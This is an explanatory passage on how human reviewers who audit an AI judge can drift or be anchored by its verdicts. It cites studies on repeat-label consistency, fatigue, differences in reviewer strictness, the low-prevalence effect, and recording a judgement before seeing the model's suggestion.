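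Hidden repeats show how consistent a reviewer is. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes two annotators who marked which uses of a rhetorical device they found annoying. On 80 repeated items, the first annotator gave the same label again on 61 and the second on 67. The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels also rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which one annotator scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

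Rater drift is a lasting change in how someone grades. In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, a study of clinical exams, examiners scored the same recorded performances about 6% lower when they saw them late in the sequence. Large declines may be uncommon. Of 2,571 people who each labelled 200 images, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) identified 18 whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second half. Fatigue is one possible cause. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found that annotators gave longer runs of identical labels and agreed less in later batches.

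A change of reviewers can also look like drift. In the job-interview study, Zhang and Esposito found that two reviewers differed in strictness by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter one joined and took about half the work, that alone lowered the average score by roughly 0.4. This flattened the raw trend, although the agent had improved by an estimated 0.53. They could separate the two effects because both reviewers scored recordings from the same batches. The adjustment assumes that each reviewer's strictness is constant, so if both became stricter together, the agent would seem to get worse. Mixing old items into each audit, as suggested for Pinterest's golden set, would help reveal this.

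Reviewers' thresholds may also shift as harm becomes rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people search images for a target. When targets are rare, miss rates can rise from 10% to 30% or 40%, mainly because people demand more evidence before reporting one. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead start to count more borderline cases as targets. Moderating text is a different task, but keeping the share of harmful items in an audit roughly constant would reduce the risk of such shifts.

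### Reviewers who see the verdict first

An audit can miss drift if reviewers see the judge's verdict before giving their own. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label the themes in conversations about health and city life, some with suggestions from a language model. The labels moved towards the suggestions of whichever model people saw. GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.47 against labels from people who saw no suggestions, and 0.79 against labels from people who saw its suggestions. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way, although the two models often suggested different themes.

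Telling reviewers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this, and the suggestions did not save time. The reviewers were crowdworkers on a subjective task, so specialists applying a clear policy might resist the suggestions better.

In the first example, if reviewers accepted half of the verdicts they would otherwise have rejected, measured disagreement would be 6.5% instead of 13%. Random selection doesn't prevent this, because the error is in the labels. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a simple remedy in which annotators record their own judgement before they see the judge's verdict. A team can then use the first label to measure drift and still let reviewers reconsider when the verdict reveals something they overlooked.
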